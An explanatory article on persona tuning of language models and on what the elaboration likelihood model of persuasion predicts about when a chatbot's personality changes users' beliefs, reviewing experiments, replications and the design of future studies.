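# Persona-tuned language models and persuasion: what the elaboration likelihood model predicts about when a chatbot's personality changes beliefs

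## What are persona tuning and the elaboration likelihood model?

Persona tuning means giving a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) a particular character, such as warm, stern, playful or expert. The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion that the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and the 1980s. It describes when people change their minds because of the arguments they hear and when they do so for other reasons, such as liking or trusting the speaker. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, note that researchers increasingly apply theories of this kind to text that language models write. If a chatbot's character works on people as a human speaker's charm or reputation does, the theory predicts that the character should matter most to people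 who are not examining what the chatbot tells them.

### Three ways to give a language model a persona

A large language model is trained on a very large body of text to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its persona is the character it presents through tone, style, claimed role or claimed identity. A chatbot has a persona even when nobody has customised it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) treats the ordinary "AI assistant" as a persona that developers aim for but don't fully specify. Researchers use the word in different ways. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) uses "personality" for a stable set of dispositions and "persona" for a role or style that a prompt or situation brings out. This sense of "persona" is the useful one for studying persuasion,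 because users encounter only the text and the character it presents, whether or not stable dispositions lie behind it.

Developers can give a model a persona by writing instructions, training it further, or altering its internal activity while it runs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares these three methods across fifty target behaviours.

The simplest method is the system prompt, a block of text that the developer places before the conversation. A persona prompt can be a single line, such as "Take the role of an elementary-school tutor", an example from *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025). Adding this line changes the context the model uses to predict each token, but not the model itself. Experimenters usually want more control than one line gives. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) wrote a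 prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5 that set the topic and the side to argue, then described either an extrovert or an introvert. They took keywords for the description from a standard personality questionnaire and added known habits of speech, such as introverts using fewer words about social life.

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize prompting a model with descriptions like "You are the life of the party." They argue that a language model doesn't attend parties, so the description gives little information about how such a person writes. They also point out that researchers often take these descriptions from the same questionnaires they later use to test the persona.

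A persona can also be added through further training. Li and colleagues trained models on 100,000 short dialogues that express high or low levels of a trait, which they built using Facebook posts by people whose trait scores had been recorded. Maiya and colleagues start from a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements, which they call a "constitution". The one for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answers many questions with this list in its prompt, and the smaller model being trained answers the same questions without it. Training then makes the smaller model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own original ones. Finally, the partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on those too. The finished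 model shows the persona without instructions in its prompt. Companies do something similar, called "character training", but do not publish full details.

According to Maiya and colleagues, persona tuning changes a model's manner more than the content of its answers. For example, when a user asks where to buy steroids, all of their trained versions decline to help, but the sarcastic one jokes about bodybuilders and the caring one gently suggests something healthier.

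The remaining method changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A researcher records the activations for many extroverted passages and many introverted ones, then subtracts the introverted average from the extroverted average to get a direction, v, that roughly represents extroversion. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) describe scaling v to length one, multiplying it by a number β and adding the result to the model's activation h, which becomes h + βv. A larger β strengthens the trait, and a negative β reverses it. The model does not need retraining. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) extends the method to several traits at once, as an alternative to training a separate model for every combination.

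Which method works best depends on how personality is measured. Li and colleagues found that training beat prompting on two standard personality questionnaires. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared all three methods on four models and found prompting the most effective overall, especially when the prompt included examples. Their trained models did well on a multiple-choice personality test but worse when the researchers judged open-ended answers and writing style. Injection into the activations gave the smoothest control of intensity, but strong injection made the text less fluent. In their tests of emotional tone on one small model, a prompt with examples produced the intended emotion in 87% of open-ended answers. Strong injection into every layer produced it in 92%, but the fluency rating fell to 2.4 out of 5, from 5.0 with no steering. The open-ended measures matter more for persuasion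 than the questionnaires do, because users read what the chatbot writes and don't see its test scores.

### Persona and personalisation, attitude and belief

Persona tuning is easy to confuse with personalisation. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing and personalisation, distinguishes the two by whose persona is involved. In role-playing the persona belongs to the language model, whereas in personalisation it belongs to the user, and the system fits its output to that user. For example, a chatbot that speaks to everybody as a cheerful nurse has a persona but doesn't personalise, while one that keeps the same neutral voice but raises school costs with parents and pensions with retired people is personalising.

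A chatbot can have a particular personality that also happens to match the user's, so an experiment has to separate the effects of the two. Eder and colleagues measured how extroverted each participant was, then randomly assigned them an extroverted or introverted chatbot. This design lets them test separately whether an extroverted chatbot does better in general and whether a chatbot does better when its personality matches the user's.

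Attitudes and beliefs are different outcomes. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, define attitudes as people's general evaluations of themselves, other people, objects and issues. A belief is what someone takes to be true. People combine their beliefs about a product or an issue into an overall evaluation (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983, *Central and Peripheral Routes*), but beliefs and attitudes can also change separately. For example, a voter may come to believe that a tax will raise less than promised and still support it as firmly as before.

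Experiments often blend attitudes and beliefs. Eder and colleagues asked people to rate a statement that higher taxes on the rich are a fair way to fund public services, which is an evaluation, and another that they could harm innovation and jobs, which is mostly a belief about consequences. Strictly speaking, the elaboration likelihood model is a theory of attitudes, so applying it to a chatbot that corrects or implants factual beliefs stretches it a little.

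### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, psychologists had collected a lot of data on persuasion but still disagreed about how it worked. Attributing a message to an expert increased agreement in some studies, made no difference in others, and reduced agreement in a few. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that such differences could be explained by how much the audience was thinking about the message.

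Petty and Cacioppo's central term is elaboration, the extent to which a person thinks about the merits of the arguments in a message. Someone who elaborates compares each argument with what they already know, draws inferences from it and reaches their own judgement, which takes more than paying attention or remembering. Petty and Cacioppo treat elaboration as a continuum. In their example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers, recalculates the household's taxes under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible, and a third rejects it because it is a tax increase. Most people on most issues fall somewhere between the first citizen and the other two, which is sensible because nobody has time to examine every message they receive in a day.

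How carefully a person scrutinizes a message depends on motivation and ability, and careful scrutiny requires both. Motivation rises when the issue has consequences for the person, which Petty and Cacioppo call personal relevance. It is also higher in people with a strong need for cognition, a measurable tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on knowledge of the subject, how comprehensible the message is, the time available and the absence of distraction. An engineer who understands bridges but does not care about a particular bridge will think little about it. A worried patient who cannot follow the medical argument will want to assess it but may have to rely on whether the doctor seems trustworthy.

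When motivation and ability are both high, people change their attitudes by the central route, which means examining the arguments. When either is low, any change tends to come by the peripheral route, through something else. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice test. The first has studied and works out each answer from knowledge of the subject. The second has not studied and reasons that "a" is seldom correct or that "c" has already come up twice. The second student's answers aren't random and may take some effort, but they are peripheral because that effort goes into test-taking in general and none of it into the merits of the options. Similarly, a listener might reason quite elaborately that a speaker who argues against her own interests must be sincere, and accept her conclusion on that basis. Petty and Cacioppo count this as the peripheral route too.

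A peripheral cue is a feature of the speaker or setting that can shift attitudes without anyone examining the arguments. Attractive speakers, expert credentials, pleasant food and the number of arguments have served as cues in experiments. An argument is any information in the message that the person considers relevant to the true merits of the case, so the same element can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The scenery may be relevant information about the product to teenage smokers who care about their image, but it is just a pleasant picture to an older non-smoker. The twenty reasons may work as a cue for teenage non-smokers, because a long list makes the case look good to someone who never reads it.

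Researchers define argument quality by the thoughts an argument provokes. They collect arguments, show them to a test group and record what people think in response. An argument counts as strong if people who examine it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they mostly raise objections (counterarguing). This measures what convinces a given population on reflection, so a strong argument may still be logically invalid or false. Petty and Cacioppo note that experimenters sometimes make up the information in their arguments.

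Careful thought, at the high end of the elaboration continuum, can be objective or biased. A couple comparing mortgages wants the best loan from any bank, so their scrutiny is likely to be fairly objective. Parents weighing evidence that their child is a delinquent may think just as hard, but mainly in one direction.

The theory's main prediction is that the less people elaborate, the more their attitudes depend on cues relative to arguments. In the middle of the continuum, both cues and arguments can have some influence.

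Petty and Cacioppo also claim that attitudes people form centrally should last longer, resist later attack better and predict behaviour better than attitudes they form peripherally. Someone who weighs eight arguments repeatedly draws on what they already know about the issue. This ties the new attitude to many other things they know, which makes it easier to recall and gives them material to defend it. They may also hold it more confidently because they remember having thought about it. Someone who simply notes that an expert is in favour draws on their knowledge of the issue once, if at all. The comparison assumes that both people saw the same message and changed their attitudes by the same amount. Petty and Cacioppo allow that peripheral attitudes can become durable too, but expect this to take more exposures to the message and the cue, which is one reason advertisers repeat themselves.

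### The examination experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the trade-off directly in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). Their participants were 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students were told that the university was reviewing its academic policies and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student then listened to a recording which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating, a proposal most students could be expected to dislike.

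The experimenters independently varied personal relevance, source expertise and argument quality, which gave eight versions of the experiment. Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, in time to affect them, and half that they would take effect in ten years. Half were told that the recording drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor, and the others that it drew on a report by a class at a local high school. The same man spoke in every recording. The strong arguments used statistics and other data, for instance that such examinations had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak arguments relied on opinion and anecdote, such as the story of a friend of the author's who had taken one of these examinations and now held a prestigious academic post.

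Both versions were the same length and each contained eight arguments. Chaiken (1980) had varied the number of arguments in an earlier experiment, but Petty and colleagues deliberately kept it equal because they saw that a listener could count arguments without thinking about any of them. To react differently to eight good arguments and eight poor ones, a listener has to consider their content.

Afterwards the students rated the examination on several scales, which the experimenters combined into one standardised score, with higher scores being more favourable. A separate group of 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

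| When the exam would begin | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the examination was a year away, strong arguments scored about 1.1 points higher than weak ones, averaged over the two sources, and the expert scored only about 0.1 points higher than the high-school class. When the examination was ten years away, the advantage of strong arguments shrank to about 0.3 points and the expert's advantage grew to about 0.7. This is the trade-off the theory predicts. There was stronger statistical evidence for the change in the effect of argument quality. The change in the effect of expertise only just reached the conventional threshold for significance (F = 3.92, p < .05), and some later attempts to replicate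 findings of this kind have failed.

At low relevance, the expert had a clear advantage only with weak arguments, where the scores were 0.25 for the expert and −0.64 for the non-expert source. With strong arguments, the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the eight groups differed significantly from the students who had heard no message, and both had heard strong arguments about an examination that would affect them. The experiment therefore shows that an expert label can create a difference in attitude between two inattentive audiences. It gives much weaker evidence that the label changed anyone's attitude from what it would have been with no message.

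The students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones, but recall had almost no relation to agreement and did not depend on relevance. Petty and colleagues concluded that the students were persuaded by evaluating the arguments rather than by memorising them, though they inferred this thinking from the pattern of attitudes and did not record it directly. The students also rated how qualified the author was to speak, and the strength of his arguments affected this rating more than what the experimenters had said about him. On an 11-point scale, the expert label raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6, whatever the label.

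### The expert source and the chatbot

That last result matters for chatbots because a persona usually reaches the user through the chatbot's wording. In the Missouri study, the cue was separate from the message. The students read about the author beforehand, so the experimenters could replace the Carnegie Commission with a high-school class without altering the recording. A chatbot's claimed identity can also be separate from its message. If only the first line on the screen changes, to introduce the chatbot as a medical specialist, the design is very close to the one from 1981.

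Tone and style are harder to separate from the argument. For *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) built eight charity chatbots whose personalities were conveyed only through language. Each combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. An authoritative manner seems similar to the expert label, but without the credentials. Emotional reasoning is harder to classify because it changes the kind of reason the chatbot gives for donating. For a donor who thinks suffering is what matters, that reason is an argument in Petty and Cacioppo's sense. Even in the steroid example, the replies differ in content as well as manner. Every version declines, but the sarcastic one mentions legal supplements, while the caring one steers the user towards healthier approaches.

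Chaiken's study is the closer precedent for a friendly persona that claims no expertise. She found that a likable communicator changed opinions more among people with little involvement in the issue, but made no difference among highly involved people, who responded to the number of arguments. This fits the same trade-off, with likability in place of expertise. But her communicator's message was fixed, like the Missouri report. A chatbot replies in character to what the user writes throughout the conversation, and its character might affect how hard the user thinks as well as whom the user trusts. It is therefore unclear whether a persona is the same kind of cue as the expert source in the 1981 experiment.

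## In what ways could a chatbot's persona change a belief?

People often summarise the elaboration likelihood model as saying that arguments persuade by the central route and the speaker's traits by the peripheral route. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026), for example, lists the speaker's attractiveness among the "superficial cues" of the peripheral route and mentions no other role for it. If this summary were complete, a persona could persuade only users who were not examining the arguments.

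According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, any variable can change attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a peripheral cue, or by affecting how much people think and how favorable their thoughts are. Later work found that a speaker can also change attitudes by making people more confident in thoughts they have already had. How a persona works depends largely on how much the user is thinking, so the same chatbot may persuade two users in different ways.

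### When people think little

Suppose a health service runs a chatbot with the persona of a friendly, experienced nurse, and the chatbot recommends that adults check their blood pressure at home. A user who is only half paying attention might agree just because nurses tend to know about such things. For this user the persona is a peripheral cue, and weaker arguments would have persuaded them nearly as well.

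In Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a rule like "experts know best" is a heuristic. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that people learn these rules from experience and use one only if it comes to mind and seems reliable. People learned to trust nurses by dealing with human nurses, so they may not extend that trust to a chatbot that calls itself a nurse. Likability may transfer more easily. In Chaiken's 1980 experiment, participants read an interview in which a university administrator praised or disparaged undergraduates and later gave an opinion on an issue such as changing from semesters to trimesters. Participants judged the administrator's likability from text alone, as chatbot users usually do.

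Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe several explanations Petty has offered for why cues lose influence when people think hard. People may be thinking of the arguments rather than the speaker when they report their attitudes. The arguments may outweigh the cue's initial effect. Or people may remember the speaker but decide that the speaker is irrelevant.

These explanations have different implications for chatbots because a chatbot's tone is present in every message, while a reader can easily forget an author's name that appeared once at the top of a page. If cues weaken because people stop thinking about the speaker, a persona conveyed through tone should keep more of its influence on careful users than an expert label does. If people deliberately discount the speaker, the persona should lose as much influence as the label.

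### When people think a moderate amount

Many users care a little about the subject but aren't sure whether the message is worth reading carefully. The speaker can influence that decision. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 experiment by Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher in which people examined arguments more carefully when the source was socially attractive. Attractiveness increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak.

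The nurse persona could therefore make the chatbot less persuasive. A user who would have skimmed a bland message and vaguely agreed might read the nurse's message carefully, notice that its reasons are weak, and end up less convinced, even if they like the nurse.

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model allows for an appealing speaker to make people think either more or less, but doesn't predict which. The heuristic-systematic model gives one reason to expect less thought. As Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe it, people put in effort only until they are as confident in their judgement as they want to be. They can get some of that confidence from a speaker's credibility with little effort, so a user who doesn't need to be very sure may think no further.

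A clash between the speaker and the content can make people think more carefully. In an experiment published in 1991, Maheswaran and Chaiken found that people who considered the task unimportant thought carefully only when the cue and the content conflicted. By the same logic, a chatbot that sounds authoritative but gives flimsy reasons might prompt an indifferent user to think carefully.

### When people think hard

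A persona can affect what people think even when they think carefully. The best-known evidence is Chaiken and Maheswaran's (1994) *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*. They gave participants a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100, and independently varied the importance of the task, the source of the description and the quality of its arguments.

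In the high-importance condition, participants learned that they were among a small number of respondents, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would be available in their area. In the low-importance condition, they learned that they were part of a large group, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would be available elsewhere. The description came from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Participants then rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

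| Importance | Arguments | What influenced attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong, weak or ambiguous | The source alone |
| High | Clear, but at odds with the source | The arguments alone, through people's thoughts |
| High | Clear, and in line with the source | The arguments, through people's thoughts, and the source directly |
| High | Ambiguous | People's thoughts, which the source had biased, and the source directly |

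When the arguments were ambiguous, careful readers of the same text had more favourable thoughts if they believed it came from *Consumer Reports* rather than Kmart. The source also had a "direct" effect, meaning one that the listed thoughts did not account for. One reason for caution is that participants rated the machine before listing their thoughts, so some of the thoughts may be justifications for the rating.

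People often ask chatbots questions on which the evidence is mixed. Suppose the nurse chatbot reports that home monitoring helps slightly on average and that cheap devices vary in accuracy. A careful user who trusts the nurse may think the small benefit is worth having. If a shop assistant persona gave the same facts, the user might think it isn't worth the price. In both cases the user would have thought hard and would probably feel they had decided based on the facts.

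Two other experiments from the same tradition support the idea of biased thought. In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), college-aged participants in a happy or sad mood read a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source had more influence on the attitudes of sad readers and biased their thoughts. This makes sense if the sad readers were thinking about the message and the source was shaping those thoughts. If cues worked best on people who think less, we would expect the source to influence happy readers more, since a good mood often reduces careful thinking.

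Darke and colleagues (1998), whose work Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, told students that 80% of their fellow students supported, or opposed, a comprehensive examination, but gave them no arguments. Students who expected to take the examination had thoughts that leaned towards the majority view, and these thoughts then influenced their attitudes. These students also gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 students than to a poll of ten, while students whom the examination would not affect followed both polls equally. Careful people can therefore judge the quality of a cue as well as that of an argument. A careful user might give little weight to a chatbot's claim to be a nurse, because anyone can write that into a prompt.

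### When the persona is itself evidence

A speaker's trait can also be relevant to the issue. Kruglanski and Thompson give the example of an attractive person advertising a beauty product. A viewer who is thinking carefully may take the person's looks as evidence that the product works, though they would be irrelevant to the merits of a savings account.

As with the cigarette advertisement, relevance depends on the person. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* discusses research by Snyder and DeBono (1985), who found that people very concerned with how they appeared to others would pay more for products whose advertisements promoted an image, such as a cosy evening with coffee. People who cared little about this would pay more when the advertisements described the product's attributes. Petty and Cacioppo count both groups as following the central route.

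On most topics, a chatbot's personality has no bearing on the merits of its argument; a playful tone is not evidence about tax policy. But if the nurse chatbot argues that the health service should use chatbots for routine follow-up calls, its patience and clarity demonstrate what it is recommending. Similarly, a companion chatbot's personality is relevant to whether someone should keep subscribing to it. If the persona persuades careful users in cases like these, that does not show they are falling for a superficial cue, because the persona is part of the evidence.

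### When people have already formed their thoughts

A persona can also affect how much people trust their own thoughts. *Self-validation theory* (Briñol and Petty, 2021) proposes that a thought has more influence on judgement and action when the person perceives it as valid. Two people can therefore have the same thoughts about a message but reach different attitudes because one is surer of those thoughts.

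A user might read an unsigned message about home monitoring, think the reasons are good, and only then learn that hospital nurses wrote it. The user may then feel more confident that the favourable reaction was correct. If the user had found the reasons poor, the nurses' credibility could strengthen the user's doubts and make the message less persuasive, because a weak case from a well-informed source suggests that no better case exists.

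The effect of a source's credibility seems to depend on when people learn about the source. In experiments with careful readers, credibility mostly affected which thoughts people had if they learned about the source before the message, and their confidence in those thoughts if they learned about it afterwards. This distinction is less clear in a conversation. A chatbot usually introduces itself at the start, which favours biased thought, but each of its replies also comes after the user has reacted to the previous one. A warm chatbot that keeps telling users they have made a good point might raise their confidence more directly than claiming expertise would.

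### The predictions as a regression

A regression can express the basic trade-off between arguments and cues. Let Shift be how far a person's attitude moves towards the chatbot's position. A is 1 for strong arguments and 0 for weak ones, P is 1 for an appealing persona and 0 for a neutral one, and E is 1 for high elaboration and 0 for low. Then:

Shift = b0 + b1A + b2P + b3E + b4(A×E) + b5(P×E)

Among people who are thinking little, the effect of strong arguments is b1 and the effect of an appealing persona is b2. Among people who are thinking hard, those effects are b1 + b4 and b2 + b5. If the persona is a cue, arguments should matter more when people think harder, so b4 should be positive, and the persona should matter less, so b5 should be negative.

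The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. They are shifts on a 100-point attitude scale.

| Elaboration | Arguments | Neutral persona | Appealing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 4 | 8 |
| Low | Strong | 5 | 9 |
| High | Weak | 2 | 2 |
| High | Strong | 12 | 12 |

With weak arguments, a neutral persona and low elaboration, the shift is 4 points, so b0 = 4. At low elaboration, strong arguments add 1 point, so b1 = 1, and the appealing persona adds 4, so b2 = 4. With weak arguments and a neutral persona, high elaboration reduces the shift from 4 to 2, so b3 = −2.

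At high elaboration, strong arguments add 10 points instead of 1, so b4 = 10 − 1 = 9. The appealing persona adds 0 points instead of 4, so b5 = 0 − 4 = −4. For a careful person who hears strong arguments from an appealing persona, the model gives 4 + 1 + 4 − 2 + 9 − 4 = 12, which matches the table.

An experimenter who ignored elaboration here would find that the persona adds 2 points on average, even though it adds 4 points for half the people and none for the other half. In the weak-argument row at high elaboration, the persona added nothing, although people had plenty of room to move further. If the experiment had used only strong arguments, a sceptic could say that the persona added nothing because careful people had already moved as far as they were going to.

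Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found this pattern with human endorsers in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Undergraduates saw a magazine advertisement that made strong or weak arguments for a product and showed either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsing it. Argument quality had more effect on students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who were not. The 1981 examination experiment had a similar result for the source's expertise.

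With equal groups, the standard error of the interaction b5 is twice that of the persona's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about four times as many participants. A study large enough to find an average effect may therefore be far too small to show whether the effect depends on elaboration. A non-significant b5 from such a study is little evidence for or against such a dependence.

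The equation also leaves out the moderate case, where an appealing persona makes people read more carefully. Including it requires a third level of elaboration and a term for the combination of arguments and persona, b6(A×P). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moderately thoughtful people shift as follows.

| Arguments | Neutral persona | Appealing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 2 |
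| Strong | 7 | 10 |

Within this group, the persona adds 3 points to strong arguments and takes 3 away from weak ones, so b6 = 3 − (−3) = 6, but the persona's average effect is zero. A researcher who compared only the two personas would report that personality made no difference, even though it changed the outcome for everyone.

### Can the theory fit any result?

The theory may look impossible to refute because a persona can play so many roles in it. Simply Psychology's teaching page *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists this among the standard criticisms. If a persona persuades people, a researcher could say it acted as a cue. If it persuades only careful people, the researcher could say it biased their thoughts or served as an argument. If it backfires, the explanation could be that it made people notice weak arguments, and if it does nothing, that the arguments overrode it.

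Each role should produce a different pattern across conditions. The table shows the expected effects of an appealing persona, assuming that it makes people think more in the moderate case.

| Role of the persona | Elaboration | Effect on agreement | Effect on thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Low | Increases it whatever the arguments | Little or none |
| Influence on amount of thought | Moderate | Increases it for strong arguments, reduces it for weak ones | More thoughts about the arguments |
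| Bias | High | Increases it mainly when arguments are ambiguous | More favourable thoughts |
| Argument | High | Increases it only where the trait is relevant to the issue | People give the trait as a reason |
| Source of confidence | High | Increases it for strong arguments, reduces it for weak ones | Similar thoughts, but more confidence in them |

This reply is good, but attitudes alone can't distinguish a persona that makes people think more from one that makes them more confident, because both make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. The experimenter has to look at people's thoughts as well. Researchers also have no agreed point at which low elaboration becomes moderate. If they decide how much participants were thinking only after seeing the results, the objection is right and the theory can explain anything. The theory makes a risky prediction only when they set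 the level of elaboration beforehand.

Some results would then count against the elaboration likelihood model. Suppose the arguments are clear and the persona's traits are irrelevant to the issue, yet the persona influences careful people as much as careless ones, without changing their thoughts or their confidence. None of the roles predicts that. A smaller effect among careful people would not be enough to count against the model. Chaiken and Maheswaran found a direct effect of the source on careful readers when clear arguments agreed with it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood take this as support for the heuristic-systematic model, in which the two kinds of processing can add together, and describe the elaboration likelihood model as treating its routes as mutually exclusive. But Petty, whom Kruglanski and Thompson quote, expects both routes to have some influence at most points on the continuum.

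Kruglanski and Thompson make the more basic objection that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people reason from both in the same way. In their example, an environmental specialist called Dr Smith says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener reasons that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned. Another reasons that experts are right and Dr Smith is an expert. Both listeners apply a general rule to a particular fact. On this view, a persona matters more to inattentive people only when it is easier to take in than the arguments. An experiment that compares a three-word job title with a page of statistics can't show whether people are responding to the kind of information or to its length.

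### What an experiment would need

To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would need to vary:

- the arguments, using strong, ambiguous and weak versions that a separate group has rated, and keeping each version the same across personas;
- the persona, with a neutral version and a condition without any persona, to show whether the appealing version helps or the neutral one hurts;
- elaboration, at three levels if possible, by assigning people to conditions that differ in personal relevance or distraction;
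- whether the persona's traits are relevant to the issue;
- whether people learn about the persona before or after the arguments;
- how long and how difficult the information about the persona is, compared with the arguments.

Researchers would also need to measure attitudes before and after the message, ask people to list their thoughts, and ask how confident they are in each one. A manipulation check should show whether participants noticed the persona, and a separate measure should show whether the high-elaboration group thought more. Few experiments could include all of this, because three kinds of argument, three persona conditions and three levels of elaboration already make 27 groups. A researcher who cares mainly about one role of the persona can drop the conditions that don't bear on it. For example, a test of whether the persona makes people read more carefully can leave out ambiguous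 arguments.

Keeping the arguments the same is especially hard when a chatbot writes its own replies. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup that could help, though it was designed for a different purpose. Persuaders had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing information about the proposals. In one experiment, the target was a simple bot with fixed values. Charm had no effect on the bot, because it changed its choice only when new information made another proposal fit those values better.

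OpenAI's o3 model did very well against this bot when it could see what the bot knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out. With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders, though the difference was significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric may explain some of its success with people. They did not vary o3's persona, but a researcher could test warm and neutral versions of the same chatbot on a bot like this before testing them on people. If the warm version persuaded the bot more often, the two versions would differ in the information they revealed, and a difference between them in a later experiment with people might be due to that information rather than to warmth.

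## How well has the elaboration likelihood model held up in tests?

Researchers testing the elaboration likelihood model with human speakers have mostly studied whether strong arguments have a bigger advantage over weak ones when people think harder (b4 in the regression above). They have less often tested the prediction that matters most for chatbot personas, that a speaker's appeal has less influence on people who think harder (b5), and the results of those tests are more mixed.

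### Do arguments matter more to people who think harder?

The broadest evidence comes from Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 134 effects from earlier experiments comparing strong and weak arguments under central and peripheral processing. According to Simply Psychology, he found that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones under central processing than under peripheral processing, as the model predicts.

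The effect was weaker in experiments that measured attitudes both before and after the message. Chatbot researchers often need this design, because it shows how far each person moved. The effect may be weaker because people who have just stated an opinion are reluctant to abandon it a few minutes later, however good the arguments are. Carpenter also found that ratings of the strength of each experiment's manipulation did not reliably predict the size of its effect. Stronger manipulations ought to produce larger effects, although the ratings may have been too crude to show this.

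Most of the experiments used students and artificial topics, and pooling their results can't correct for that. The average effect will also be too large if researchers mainly published the experiments that found the predicted effect.

### The dispute over need for cognition

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested the same prediction using a personality trait. Students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a need for cognition scale read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their university. Those who enjoyed thinking distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments than the others did. The interaction between the trait and argument strength was large, accounting for 17% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained.

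Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated this experiment and nine other studies at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada, mainly to find out whether results change over the academic semester. The 2,365 students in the replication of this experiment rated strong arguments as better than weak ones, but argument quality explained only 3.3% of the variance, compared with 59% in 1983. Need for cognition did not detectably change the effect of argument quality.

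Ebersole and colleagues considered several explanations:

- They had measured need for cognition with six questions, which gave a less reliable score than the original 34 (0.67 against 0.87). By the standard formula, this should shrink the interaction by about a quarter, which is far too little to make it disappear.
- Their strong and weak arguments might have differed too little. But sites where argument quality had a larger effect did not show a larger interaction. If anything, they showed a smaller one.
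- The original study had left out people with middling scores. When Ebersole and colleagues did the same, they still found no interaction.

Their outcome measure was also a rating of argument quality, based on five questions about the article. Strictly speaking, they tested whether people who like thinking are better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The theory depends on this being true, but the measure doesn't show whether attitudes towards the exam changed.

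Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the Many Labs 3 replication had several methodological limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of these by comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with a revised one. They found the interaction only with the revised procedure.

Several of the replicators then repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) report that the interaction appeared with the revised procedure but was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated. The difference between the two procedures was not significant (p = .135). The table shows their result in the same units as the earlier ones.

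| Experiment | Interaction, as share of variance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) | 17% | 6% to 29% |
| Many Labs 3 (2016) | 0.005% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Revised procedure, nine sites (2017) | 2.4% | 0.6% to 5.3% |

The interaction exists under at least one procedure, which the replicators recommend for future work, with large samples. But if the 2017 figure is right, the original estimate was about seven times too high. The 1983 analysis had 114 participants, and a study of that size would detect an interaction that explains 2.4% of the variance only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes more than 300 participants.

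It is still unclear why Many Labs 3 found no effect. The direct comparison of procedures was inconclusive, but the intervals in the last two rows do not overlap, which suggests that some difference in procedure or participants affected the results. A chatbot experiment that uses a short need for cognition scale to separate careful users from careless ones could easily miss a real difference between them.

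### Does credibility matter less to people who think harder?

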